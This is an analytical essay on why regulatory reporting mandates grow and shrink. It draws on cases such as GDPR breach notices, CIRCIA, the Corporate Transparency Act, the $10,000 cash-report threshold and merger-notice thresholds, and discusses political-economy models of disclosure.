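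The law required CISA to issue a final rule by October 2025, but shortly before that date the agency moved its target to May 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) reported. A funding lapse at its parent department delayed public meetings until June, and Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a third target, September. At the June meetings, officials responded to calls for a narrower rule by asking for exact wording and objective criteria, but did not commit to changes.

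CIRCIA's final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The agency had just introduced a more detailed form, but companies' use of it is voluntary. A count of statutes would show a large expansion in 2022, even though CIRCIA has not yet required any company to file a report.

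### Why vague triggers produce too many reports

The fear that CISA will drown in minor reports has some support from Europe, where the GDPR combines an imprecise trigger with heavy penalties. An organisation has three days to decide whether a breach is "unlikely" to create a risk, often before it knows what the intruder took. If it cares only about cost, it should notify whenever

$$p \times F > c$$

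where *p* is the chance that the regulator will fine it for staying silent, *F* is the size of the fine and *c* is the cost of sending a notice. The Dutch regulator fined the travel website Booking.com €475,000 for notifying it of a breach 22 days late. If a notice takes €1,000 of staff time, then at that level of fine an organisation should notify even when the chance of punishment is only slightly above 0.2%. A clear trigger would bring *p* close to zero for minor breaches. A vague one leaves some doubt about almost all of them.

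Notifying a regulator of a breach may also start an investigation. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) warned that once a business files a notice, regulators in several member states may bring proceedings over the same facts. This gives organisations a reason to keep quiet about embarrassing breaches, so the same rule could produce too many notices about trivial breaches and too few about serious ones.

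The UK's experience fits the first half of that prediction. Its regulator received about 14,000 breach reports in the GDPR's first year, up from about 3,300 the year before. A deputy commissioner complained in 2018 that some organisations were over-reporting because they thought they had to report everything. About a third of callers to the regulator's breach line decided, after talking to its staff, that they didn't need to report their breach. The regulator closed about 12,000 cases in that first year, and more than 82% of them required no further action from the organisation. Many of those reports may still have been proper, since an organisation can deal with a serious breach well before reporting it, but such a high share suggests that much of the work achieved little.

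National differences are even more striking. In its annual survey, the law firm DLA Piper counted about 66,500 breach notices in the Netherlands between May 2018 and January 2021 and about 3,500 in Italy, which has more than three times as many people. Dutch organisations are very unlikely to have suffered 19 times as many breaches, so some of the gap must come from how organisations in each country interpret the same legal wording. The survey can't show whether the Dutch report too much or the Italians too little. The Netherlands also started earlier, with a national breach law from 2016.

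A regulator's workload can grow a great deal without any new law. Across the countries in the survey, breach notices rose from about 247 a day in the GDPR's first eight months to 443 a day in the year to January 2026, an increase of almost 80%, while the legal text stayed the same. Cyberattacks also became more common in those years, so more cautious reporting cannot explain all of the rise.

### Europe tries to raise the trigger

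In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the duty as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package for digital laws similar to the one that cut sustainability reporting.

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches to report to the regulator | All except those unlikely to result in a risk | Only those likely to result in a high risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours |
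| Where to report | National regulator | One EU entry point |
| Form | No common EU template | Common EU template |

The proposal would change the default as well as the threshold, as a side-by-side comparison of the two wordings shows (LexBlog, 2025). At present, an organisation must report a breach unless it can conclude that a risk is unlikely, whereas under the proposal it would have to report only if it concluded that a high risk was likely. The high-risk test already determines when organisations must tell the people affected, so the same judgement would cover both duties. "High risk" is open to interpretation, but the proposal lists situations likely to qualify, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*. Organisations would still have to keep an internal log of all breaches, much as they had to keep internal records after registration ended.

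Conventus Law explains that the proposal would also repeal the older breach rules for telecoms providers, so that they no longer fall under overlapping regimes. The EU's data protection authorities, which receive the notices, supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline. Their support makes a lasting cut more plausible, because the agency that collects reports often defends the requirement to file them.

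The single entry point would let organisations send notices under several laws through one website, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, but it would not remove any duty. Since 2018 the EU has added incident-reporting rules for essential services, banks and makers of digital products, and a single attack can trigger several of them. The lawyer at White & Case expected the entry point to have limited impact because some of these duties would remain outside it.

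A separate proposal from May 2025 would extend smaller firms' exemption from keeping records to organisations with fewer than 750 employees, unless their processing is likely to be high-risk. It would also drop the condition that processing be occasional. This matters more than the higher threshold, because that condition had made the existing exemption almost useless.

None of the Digital Omnibus changes to breach reporting had become law by early December 2026. On October 21, national governments agreed on a negotiating position that would replace the EU entry point with one in each member state, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Governments wanted national portals that respect differences between their laws, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. But in comments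 released by the Council of the EU, Denmark told the other governments it would have preferred a stronger simplification mandate.

The governments' position would still lengthen deadlines and change which breaches organisations must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). But according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from Sweden's main business lobby, Svenskt Näringsliv, the governments cannot start negotiating with the European Parliament until Parliament has its own position, and talks within Parliament had paused because the largest party group was split. Organisations must therefore still report under the 72-hour rule.

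### Growth, cuts and a change of purpose

Breach-reporting duties have grown, but the EU abolished registration after extending it to more and more organisations. American organisations had no general duty to notify people of breaches before 2003. They now face fifty state laws, most of which have shorter deadlines, cover more types of data or require notice to more recipients than the early versions did. In Europe, the breach duty has covered almost every organisation since 2018, and newer laws require further incident reports.

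That abolition also refutes the strict version of the asymmetry claim, and in the eight years since, no one has seriously tried to bring the general duty back. Yet the EU took more than two decades to end a duty that its own regulators found of little use, and the law that ended it gave most organisations more to do. The American record supports the looser version of the claim. State legislators have amended their breach laws many times, and the cuts, such as Tennessee's, have been small. If the Digital Omnibus passes, it will be a better test than the end of registration, because it would narrow a duty in active use with much less to replace it.

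There is less evidence that breach laws have drifted from their purpose. California wanted to help people protect themselves from identity theft, and a warning about a stolen password serves that aim. A warning about stolen genetic data serves it less well, because people can't change their genes as they can a password, though they may reasonably want to know about the theft. Fein and colleagues point out that Congress tried to prevent drift in CIRCIA by barring regulators from basing enforcement on the contents of a report.

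The UK's register shows the clearest change of purpose. Registration fees had funded the regulator, so when the GDPR ended the duty to describe data processing, the UK kept an annual fee for most organisations that handle personal data. It also kept the public register, but an entry now gives little more than the organisation's name, address and the amount it pays.

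## Why do reporting mandates grow, and why do some shrink?

The four histories cover seven separate mandates. Each expanded at some point and was also cut in at least one respect. The cuts ranged from tiny changes to the removal of most of the reporting duty.

| Mandate | What expanded | What contracted | First purpose left behind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities disclosure | Coverage (1964), content for large companies, frequency (1946, 1970), consequence (2002) | Coverage (2012), content for small companies, frequency (1950s, later reversed), consequence (1995) | Mostly not, apart from conflict minerals |
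| US toxics inventory | Coverage (more industries), content (more than twice as many chemicals) | Content (a short form, a few chemicals removed) | No |
| US greenhouse gas reporting | Coverage (47 source categories by 2024), consequence (methane charge) | Consequence (charge postponed to 2034); repeal of most coverage only proposed | No |
| EU sustainability reporting | Coverage (2022, mostly on paper), content | Coverage (2026, to below its original level) | No |
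| US export-control reports | Coverage (fast computers in 1998, chips since 2022), content (encryption in 2000) | Coverage (computers from 2000), content (encryption, 2010–2021) | Partly, as the goal became more ambitious |
| European data registration | Coverage, mostly through drift as computers spread | The whole duty (2018), though organisations keep internal records | In the UK, where the register now mainly supports a fee |
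| Data-breach notices | Coverage, frequency, audience, consequence | A few exemptions | Hardly |

The deepest cuts were usually to coverage, while content tended to grow for the organisations that still had to report. Some cuts also lasted longer than others. Congress restored the full toxics reports after two years, but nobody has seriously tried to bring back data registration. A good explanation of why mandates grow should also account for these differences.

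### Why a mandate might wither

Fung, Graham and Weil, who study disclosure policy, expect most mandates to weaken unless something sustains them. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* starts from an argument by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. When a rule costs a few organised firms a lot and benefits millions of people a little, the firms have more reason to lobby and usually win. A scandal can overcome this advantage long enough for a law to pass, but the firms still have reason to lobby after the public loses interest.

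Ben-Shahar and Schneider assumed the opposite, that nobody hears from the people who bear a disclosure rule's costs. Each assumption fits some mandates. Exporters of fast computers were organised and quickly won relief. The European employers who filed registration notices were numerous and scattered, and they kept filing for decades.

Fung, Graham and Weil think a mandate can escape erosion in two ways. The people who use the information may organise to defend the mandate, or some of the reporting firms may find that they gain from it. They placed fifteen US policies, ranging from corporate accounts and toxic releases to restaurant hygiene grades and terrorism alerts, on a chart with these two factors as its axes.

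| Political prospects | Organised users | Disclosers who gain | Expected path | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | Many | Reliable growth | Nutrition labels |
| Moderate | Strong | Few | Advances and retreats | Campaign contributions |
| Low | Weak | Many | Little lasting development | Medical errors in hospitals |
| Lowest | Weak | Few | Neglect and erosion | Union finances |

Some food manufacturers came to support nutrition labels because one federal standard was easier to follow than several state ones, and because labels helped them sell healthier products. Several of the largest manufacturers then pushed to extend labelling to sectors that Congress had left out. Many organised groups use campaign finance disclosures, but the politicians who would have to strengthen the rules must themselves disclose their donors, so they tend not to act until there is a scandal.

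The hospital example fits its region poorly. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, called for public reporting of medical errors. Large employers such as General Motors, which pay for their workers' health care, had good reason to support the idea, but they would only have used the reports. The doctors and hospitals that would have had to write them were mostly opposed, and the plan stalled.

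Mandates can also grow because a discloser's opponents push for expansion, a route the chart does not include. Unions have had to report their finances since 1959. Until 2000, a member who wanted to read a report had to visit a government office or pay for a copy, which often ran to more than a hundred pages. Few members asked for more disclosure. When the Labor Department demanded much greater detail in 2003, its support came from non-union businesses, and some people saw the change as an attempt to hinder organising.

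Fung, Graham and Weil call policies "sustainable" if they improve over time, and they count wider scope, relative to the problem, as one form of improvement, so a critic of the ratchet should use the term carefully. One of their examples is a 1990 Washington State law under which residents are told where released sex offenders live. The state added kidnappers in 1997 and, from 2002, required hotels to warn their other guests about the highest-risk offenders. Fung, Graham and Weil present these changes as steady progress in accuracy and scope, but the same amendments could serve as a clear example of a ratchet. They do accept that a policy can improve on all their measures and still fail to change anyone's behaviour.

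Their theory explains several of the contrasts between the seven mandates. Companies that had already reduced their use of toxic chemicals successfully pushed to extend the toxics inventory to industries that had been exempt. Under the theory, firms usually come to value disclosure only after they have adapted to it, which fits the contrast between American companies' defence of greenhouse gas reporting and Europe's quick retreat on sustainability reporting. Data registration, which had few active users and benefited few companies, disappeared.

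Securities disclosure fits the theory less well. According to the theory, it should be among the mandates with the best prospects. Investors are well organised, yet Congress and the SEC have repeatedly reduced what smaller companies must tell them.

### A model of slow growth and sudden cuts

*Political Pressures and the Evolution of Disclosure Regulation* (Bertomeu and Magee, 2014) uses a mathematical model to explain how the same political pressure can make disclosure requirements both grow and collapse. Each firm in the model has a value *v*, which its manager knows but investors do not. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every firm with a value below a threshold *A* must disclose it, much as accounting rules make companies report when an asset has lost value. A higher *A* means more disclosure.

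Disclosing costs a firm an amount *c*. Firms with very good news pay it voluntarily so that investors will know. Firms just above the threshold, below which disclosure is mandatory, stay silent, and they make up a share 2*c*(1 − *A*) of all firms. Investors can't tell the silent firms apart, so they price them all alike. Raising the threshold a little forces the weakest of these firms to disclose, which raises the price of the rest. Silent firms therefore favor rules that force slightly worse firms to disclose.

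In each round, a standard-setter proposes a new threshold. The proposal passes unless the share of firms opposed exceeds a limit, *α*. If it does, politicians take over and choose the rule with the most net support among firms.

While *A* is low, politicians would leave the rule alone. Only firms that would newly have to disclose oppose a small increase, and their share of all firms equals the size of the increase. The standard-setter can therefore raise *A* by at most *α* in each round.

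As *A* rises, the silent firms that benefit from the rule become fewer. A small cut would not attract much support, because it would free a few firms while lowering the price of every silent one. Complete repeal would free many more. If *c* is no more than a quarter and *A* is at least 2*c*, a share 2*c* of firms would gain from repeal and the silent firms would lose. Repeal becomes the most popular option once its net support exceeds the share of silent firms:

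$$2c - 2c(1-A) > 2c(1-A), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad A > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Beyond this tipping point, the standard-setter knows that if its proposal fails, there will be no rule. It can get at most *α* approved, so the threshold returns to its starting level.

Suppose that *c* is 0.2, *α* is 0.15 and the standard-setter wants a threshold of at least 0.6.

| Round | Threshold *A* | Silent firms (% of all firms) | Net support for repeal (% of all firms) |
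|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 34 | −19 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 28 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 22 | 18 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 34 | −19 |

Disclosure grows for four rounds and then loses three-quarters of its scope in a single round. If firms could block proposals more easily, with *α* at 0.05, growth would take longer and the final drop would be deeper. A higher cost of disclosure, *c*, never brings repeal closer. When *c* is above a quarter, it raises the tipping point to 4*c*/(4*c* + 1), because more firms stay silent and silent firms support the rule.

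The cycle does not always occur. A standard-setter that wants a threshold below the tipping point reaches that threshold and stops, and a patient one may stop at the tipping point to avoid a collapse. In the basic model, a standard-setter that cares only about value to investors never reaches the tipping point.

Several assumptions limit what the model can explain. Managers care only about their share price, and they vote after learning their own news. If enough of them voted before learning it, the rule could settle instead of cycling. Investors have no vote, and there are no scandals. The model also assumes that values are evenly spread. With other distributions, the cut would still be large but might leave some mandatory disclosure in place. The threshold concerns one kind of bad news, so the model doesn't cover changes in who reports or how often. It hardly applies to data registration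 or export notices, which don't work through share prices.

Bertomeu and Magee's model only partly fits even securities disclosure, the subject they built it for. The SEC's 2026 proposals would be a very large cut after decades of growth, as the model predicts. But the agency's new leadership wanted the cuts, whereas in the model firms force them on a reluctant standard-setter. The model also predicts that small cuts will fail, yet smaller companies have received a series of modest exemptions since 1992. The model cannot represent such exemptions because its firms differ only in their news, not in size.

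### The collapse of company-ownership reporting

The Corporate Transparency Act, a recent American mandate, shrank faster than any of the seven in the table. It required most small companies to tell the Treasury who their beneficial owners were, meaning the people who really own or control them. Congress wanted to stop criminals from hiding money behind anonymous shell companies. It passed the act over President Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), and reporting began in 2024.

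The original rule covered about 32 million companies, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026). Courts blocked it nationwide for parts of the following winter. In March 2025, under a new administration, the Treasury stopped enforcing the act against American companies and then exempted them all. Foreign companies registered in the United States still had to report their owners, except for American ones.

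When FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, announced the exemption in *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), it estimated that about 20,000 foreign companies still had to file. The notice puts their share of the original total at 0.6 per cent, but 20,000 out of 32 million is about 0.06 per cent. The smaller figure agrees with the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026), which says the Treasury exempted 99.9 per cent of businesses. FinCEN expected the annual burden to fall from about 91.6 million hours to 84,000.

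This cut came after a great many companies had complied, unlike the cut to European sustainability reporting. FinCEN estimated that businesses had already incurred about 40 per cent of the expected first-year cost. Filing did not make them support the requirement, because owners gained nothing from being listed on a confidential government register.

Business associations sued the government over this mandate on behalf of scattered owners, although Wilson's argument would suggest that it was fairly safe. Its burden was spread over millions of companies, with FinCEN estimating 90 minutes of work for a simple one, and its main users were police and prosecutors, who are well organised. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general later backed a challenge in the Supreme Court, arguing that regulating corporations is a matter for the states (Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court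 Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026)).

Fung, Graham and Weil's chart fits this case better. It places a mandate with strong users and almost no disclosers who gain in the "moderate" region, where rules expand and shrink depending on who holds office. Bertomeu and Magee's model matches the sudden drop but not what came before it, because Congress covered nearly every company at once instead of adding companies gradually. The case still loosely resembles their model, because a mandate that covers almost every company leaves few with a reason to defend it.

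The Treasury made the cut under a provision of the act that lets it exempt any class of companies whose reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to law enforcement, provided the attorney general and the homeland security secretary agree in writing. Ball worried that an agency would use delegated authority to widen its mandate, but the Treasury used this power to exempt nearly every company. It argued that most small businesses are legitimate and that banks would still have to identify a company's owners when it opened an account.

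FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026, but it may not last. On October 27, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the Treasury had in effect rewritten the act. American companies remain exempt during the case but could have to report again if the states win, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). A later administration could also restore the duty, because the statute is still in force. A small-business group had asked the Supreme Court to strike down the act for this reason, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*, but the justices declined to hear the case in October (MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026)).

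FinCEN also plans to delete the information that Americans have already submitted. If it does, restoring the mandate would mean collecting millions of reports again. The states have asked the court to halt the deletion.

### Crises, agencies and imitation

Crises explain the creation of mandates better than their later growth. The Bhopal leak led to the toxics inventory, and the ChoicePoint fraud led to a wave of breach laws. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002) gives further examples from securities law. Congress required new disclosures from brokers in 1970, after 160 brokerages had failed, and from companies in 1977, after revelations of corporate bribery. But a historian who looks for a crisis before each amendment can usually find one, so it is more revealing to look at mandates that grew in quiet periods and at alarming news that led to no new requirements.

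A crisis is neither necessary for a mandate to grow nor enough to create one. EPA made its largest additions to the toxics inventory through ordinary rulemaking in the 1990s, long after Bhopal. The 1999 report on hospitals estimated that medical errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, but no national system of public reporting followed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act fits Higgs's theory of partial retreat fairly well. Eight years after the scandals, Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's opinion, but their executives must still certify the accounts.

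The evidence that agency self-interest expands mandates, as in Ball's scenario, is mixed. CISA defined its cyber-incident mandate so broadly that members of Congress complained. But in the 1970s the SEC resisted demands to collect environmental data, and Congress later had to order it to collect reports on conflict minerals. Since 2025 the SEC, EPA and FinCEN have tried to shrink their own mandates. Agency staff may well have wanted to keep them, but political appointees made the decisions. Ball's mechanism probably works best when elected officials support an agency's ambitions or give them little attention. The European data-protection authorities are harder to explain this way, because they supported a proposal that would send them fewer breach reports.

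Imitation mostly adds new mandates instead of enlarging old ones. It is hard to tell whether the states that passed breach laws in 2005 were imitating others or responding to a crisis, because the ChoicePoint fraud had alarmed all the states at once. Alabama and South Dakota are better evidence of imitation, because they acted in 2018, when 48 other states already had laws to copy and the original scandal was 13 years old. Every state also had a sex-offender law like Washington's within about 15 years, although a 1996 federal law put pressure on states to adopt one. Imitation can spread cuts too, since some state greenhouse gas programs could shrink if EPA repeals the federal rules they refer to.

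### Compliance firms and new hazards

Lawyers, auditors and software firms earn money from reporting rules, so they have a reason to defend them. Bertomeu and Magee mention auditors' demands as one possible reason a standard-setter might prefer more disclosure. But the seven histories contain little evidence that these businesses cause mandates to grow. The clearest test is the auditor's opinion on internal controls. Auditors earn fees directly from it, but Congress still cut back the requirement. Lawyers' caution probably affects the length of reports more than the scope of the law.

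Many mandates expand simply because officials learn about a danger. EPA, for example, lowered its thresholds for persistent toxins. An agency that only wanted more reports would probably have lowered thresholds much more widely. The 2023 chip controls also responded to something new, Nvidia's redesigned chips.

Learning doesn't fully explain how mandates change, though, because officials remove useless items less readily than they add useful ones. They do sometimes remove them, as with acetone and the Cold War export list. But EPA dropped methyl ethyl ketone only under a court order, and data registration continued for many years after it stopped being useful. The United States kept requiring most notices for published encryption code until 2021, more than 20 years after it stopped requiring licences for most encryption exports.

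These delays are the best evidence for a weak ratchet. The encryption notices stayed in force, without anyone having to lobby for them, until an official made the effort to remove them. Officials have little to gain from removing a minor item, and they risk blame if it later turns out to matter. The large cuts happened when someone with a strong reason pushed for them, such as computer makers that were losing sales or a new administration committed to deregulation.

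## Do thresholds, lists and definitions keep a mandate narrow?

Officials rarely trim a mandate, so lawmakers can try to limit it from the start by fixing its scope in the text. The most common limit is a number, such as a dollar value below which nobody has to report. The effect of such a limit depends heavily on whether it is adjusted over time, as two American mandates show. Banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since 1972, and the figure has never changed. Companies planning large mergers must also notify the government, but Congress raised their threshold in 2000 and tied it to the size of the economy.

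### A threshold that stood still

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the Treasury had to collect reports that would be highly useful to investigators, but it could set the dollar threshold itself, and it chose $10,000. Banks, casinos and money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, must now file a report when a customer pays in or takes out more than that in cash in one day. The reports go into a confidential database that police and other agencies can search.

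The $10,000 threshold for currency transaction reports has not kept up with inflation. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. Businesses filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. If the threshold had risen with inflation, GAO calculated, the number would have been at least 90 per cent lower in every year since 2014.

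Congress and the Treasury also expanded the mandate deliberately. They extended it to more kinds of business, and from 1987 the Treasury made banks add together a customer's smaller transactions on the same day. The form now has 57 fields. FinCEN, which runs the system, added some of them for electronic filing, including the customer's gender and an industry code, because police had said they would be useful. In GAO's survey, about 60 per cent of law enforcement agencies rarely or never used the gender field, and about 75 per cent said the same of the industry code. These fields are officially optional, but examiners expect a bank to complete them if it knows the answer.

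By the end of fiscal 2023, law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 per cent of the 167 million reports that businesses had filed since the start of fiscal 2014. This figure is only a rough measure of use, because the portal counts a bulk download of thousands of reports as access but does not count reports that an investigator reads only in the search summary. About 91 per cent of agencies called the reports important, and 76 per cent thought a higher threshold would make it harder to fight crime. Yet 64 per cent said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports, which banks file when a transaction looks criminal.

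FinCEN's figures imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, or about $71 million a year. Most of the banks and credit unions that gave GAO an estimate put the cost between $10 and $81 per report, which would make the total at least $200 million. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, for instance by raising the threshold or widening the exemptions. A threshold of $20,000 would have removed 65 per cent of the reports in fiscal 2023. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service objected that a higher threshold would seriously damage their work. FinCEN accepted this and three other recommendations from GAO, which still lists all four as open.

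Exemptions have done little to reduce the number of reports. In 1994 Congress ordered the Treasury to create some, and banks may now stop reporting on certain low-risk business customers. Larger banks told GAO that they seldom use these exemptions, because documenting one costs more than filing the reports and carries more risk if they make a mistake.

The threshold was still $10,000 in November 2026, although pressure to raise it had grown. In March a House committee approved a bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (U.S. House of Representatives, *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, 2026). After inflation, even $30,000 would be worth less than half of the original threshold. In July the House passed a package of banking measures, but the threshold bill was not among the two provisions that its sponsor, Rep. Barry Loudermilk, listed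 as his own (Office of Rep. Barry Loudermilk, *‘Main Street Capital Access Act’ Passes House with Two Rep. Loudermilk-Sponsored Provisions*, 2026). FinCEN's director told lawmakers that month that senior Treasury officials were discussing the thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering an increase (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

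The Treasury has always had the power to change the cash-reporting threshold. Ball worried that an agency with such power would lower its threshold, and about half of the law enforcement agencies in GAO's survey thought a lower one would help them. But the Treasury has never lowered it nationally. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed in 2020 to lower a related threshold, for keeping records of cross-border transfers, from $3,000 to $250. They withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*. Inflation expanded the cash mandate instead. In 1972 dollars, the threshold has fallen to about $1,370, and the Treasury would probably have met fierce opposition if it had proposed that figure.

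### A threshold that moves

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before a large merger, and then usually to wait 30 days while the agencies decide whether to challenge the merger for reducing competition. The original threshold was $15 million, which was equivalent to about $45 million in 2000. Congress raised the threshold to $50 million that year, mostly making up for inflation, and ordered annual adjustments from 2005.

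Merger notices fell from about 4,900 in fiscal 2000 to about 1,200 in fiscal 2002. A slump in mergers after the dot-com crash explains part of the drop. But notices have stayed below the 2000 level since, even in the merger boom of 2021, when companies filed about 3,500.

| | Cash reports | Merger notices |
|---|---|---|
| First threshold | $10,000 (1972) | $15 million (1976) |
| The same sum after inflation | $72,880 (2023) | About $85 million (2026) |
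| Threshold in 2026 | $10,000 | $133.9 million |
| Earlier number of reports | 12.9 million (2002) | 4,900 (2000) |
| Later number of reports | 20.9 million (2023) | 2,000 (2024) |

The merger threshold has risen faster than consumer prices because Congress tied it to gross national product, which also rises when the country produces more. If Congress had tied it to consumer prices, it would now be about $90 million. Since 2005 the threshold has risen in real terms but stayed the same relative to the economy, so whether the mandate has contracted depends on which measure is used.

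The two mandates differ in other ways, so indexing can't fully explain their different outcomes. Merging companies have expensive lawyers and a strong interest in the rules, while most bank customers never learn that a report exists. Congress also wrote the merger threshold into a statute, whereas the Treasury set the cash threshold by rule. Still, GAO's calculation shows that indexing alone would have removed most cash reports.

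### The form grew anyway

Indexing the threshold did not limit how much the FTC could require in each merger notice. In 2024 the FTC adopted a much longer form, mandatory from February 2025, that required new written explanations and more internal documents. The FTC itself said the change more than tripled the time and expense of filing, according to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026). If the hours per notice tripled, a higher threshold would have to exempt two-thirds of the companies that file to keep total hours the same.

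The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued, and a federal judge in Texas struck down the new form on February 12, 2026. The statute lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger would break antitrust law. The judge found that the FTC had not shown that the new form met this test. The FTC had also failed to consider less burdensome options, such as asking companies to provide more information voluntarily when a merger warranted it, according to JD Supra's *Court Vacates the 2024 FTC HSR Filing Rule*.

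On March 19 an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling during the FTC's appeal, so the old form came back, Squire Patton Boggs reported. The FTC said it would still accept the longer form from companies that chose it, according to Katten. The ruling didn't change the thresholds, exemptions or fees, as BakerHostetler's *Federal Court Vacates and Sets Aside the New HSR Form* notes.

The threshold therefore limited who had to file, and three words elsewhere in the statute limited what they had to report. Those words had an effect only because a well-funded group went to court, and by then companies had used the longer form for a year. Under a similar test in the Bank Secrecy Act, reports are supposed to be highly useful. GAO concluded that parts of the cash form did not meet that standard, but it can only make recommendations, and those fields remain on the form.

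### Six ways to fix scope

Dollar thresholds are only one way to limit a mandate. The earlier histories include several others, and each has a weakness.

| How the law fixes scope | How the mandate can still grow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A number in the statute | Legislators lower it | The Williams Act threshold for large shareholders, cut from 10% to 5% in two years |
| A number an agency may change | The agency lowers it, or leaves it alone while prices rise | Persistent toxins; cash reports |
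| A closed list | Legislators add items | The data types in California's breach law |
| A list open to petition | Outsiders keep proposing items | The 12 chemicals added to the toxics inventory for 2023 |
| A purpose test | Legislators override it, or cautious firms report too much | Conflict minerals; securities filings |
| A size exemption | Prices rise, or a condition makes the exemption useless | The GDPR's exemption from record-keeping |

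A number in a statute is harder to change than one in a rule, which also makes it harder to correct. The unit matters more than where the number is set. Inflation can't erode the Williams Act threshold, which is a percentage, or the toxics inventory's thresholds, which are in pounds. But a physical unit doesn't keep a mandate narrow if the things it measures keep getting bigger, as happened with the computer-speed thresholds. The threshold of 10^26 computing operations in the state AI laws has the same weakness.

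Requiring a new statute for every addition to a list probably helps prevent expansions that companies will fight. It did little in California, where legislators repeatedly lengthened the breach law's list. Each amendment added one or two obviously sensitive kinds of data, and few legislators want to vote against protecting medical or genetic records.

A list open to petition grows more easily, but it is also the only one of the six that companies can formally ask to have shortened. That is how methyl ethyl ketone came off the toxics inventory. Companies that object to an item on California's list have to persuade the legislature.

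A purpose test can limit content, which numerical limits rarely do. But someone must have the power to enforce it, and the merger case suggests that a court enforces it better than an auditor. A court can't help if the legislature itself orders the disclosure, as it did with conflict minerals.

Each of these limits also depends on the definitions around it. The $10,000 figure stayed the same while Congress and the Treasury required more kinds of businesses to file reports. Congress later used the same figure in a separate duty for ordinary businesses that receive large cash payments. In CISA's cyber-incident proposal, an exemption based on size did little to narrow the mandate because the other definitions were so broad.

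### Firms just below a threshold

European accounting rules offer good evidence on how firms respond to a size exemption. EU countries can let small private companies publish shorter accounts and skip an audit. A company generally counts as small if it stays within two of three limits, on assets, turnover and number of employees (50). In 2023 the European Commission raised the asset and turnover limits by about a quarter to account for inflation.

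In 2018 the accounting researchers Darren Bernard, David Burgstahler and Devrimi Kaya found unusually many European private firms just below these limits. If firms ignored the rules, the number of firms should change smoothly with size, so the cluster suggests that some held down their size to avoid disclosure or an audit. A firm might do this by postponing a purchase, or by using spare cash to repay a loan before the end of the year. Many small firms fear that their accounts will show competitors how profitable they are.

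When firms keep their assets under a limit to avoid reporting, the mandate becomes somewhat narrower than its text suggests, and the firms that drop out are probably those that most dislike disclosure. But this works only for firms near the limit, because a firm with three times the permitted assets can't get under it by postponing a purchase.

A size threshold is harder to dodge when it uses a figure that someone other than the firm records, because some firms may understate their size. In France, many employment duties begin at 50 employees, and economists have long noticed a cluster of firms with 49. Most of those duties are not reporting mandates, and some, such as setting up a works council, cost much more than filling in a form. French researchers later found that the cluster was clear in the headcounts firms declared for tax purposes but much weaker in official payroll records, so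 many of the firms had probably understated their size.

Avoidance can also make a mandate grow, because officials respond to it with new rules. Some bank customers split a large deposit into several smaller ones to avoid a report, which is a crime. The Treasury responded by telling banks to add transactions together. Banks must also file a suspicious activity report when they notice splitting, and they reported more than 900,000 instances a year from 2019 to 2023. One large bank told GAO that it identifies people making cash transactions of $500 or more, in case they later add up to more than the $10,000 reporting threshold.

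### When the danger is below the threshold

A threshold can keep a mandate small and still fail if the harm comes from cases it leaves out. The best evidence comes from mergers. The economist Thomas Wollmann studied an increase in the reporting threshold in 2001 that suddenly exempted many smaller mergers. He found that investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors also became more common among these deals, relative to deals that companies still had to report. Antitrust agencies could still challenge the exempt mergers, but they seldom heard about them in time.

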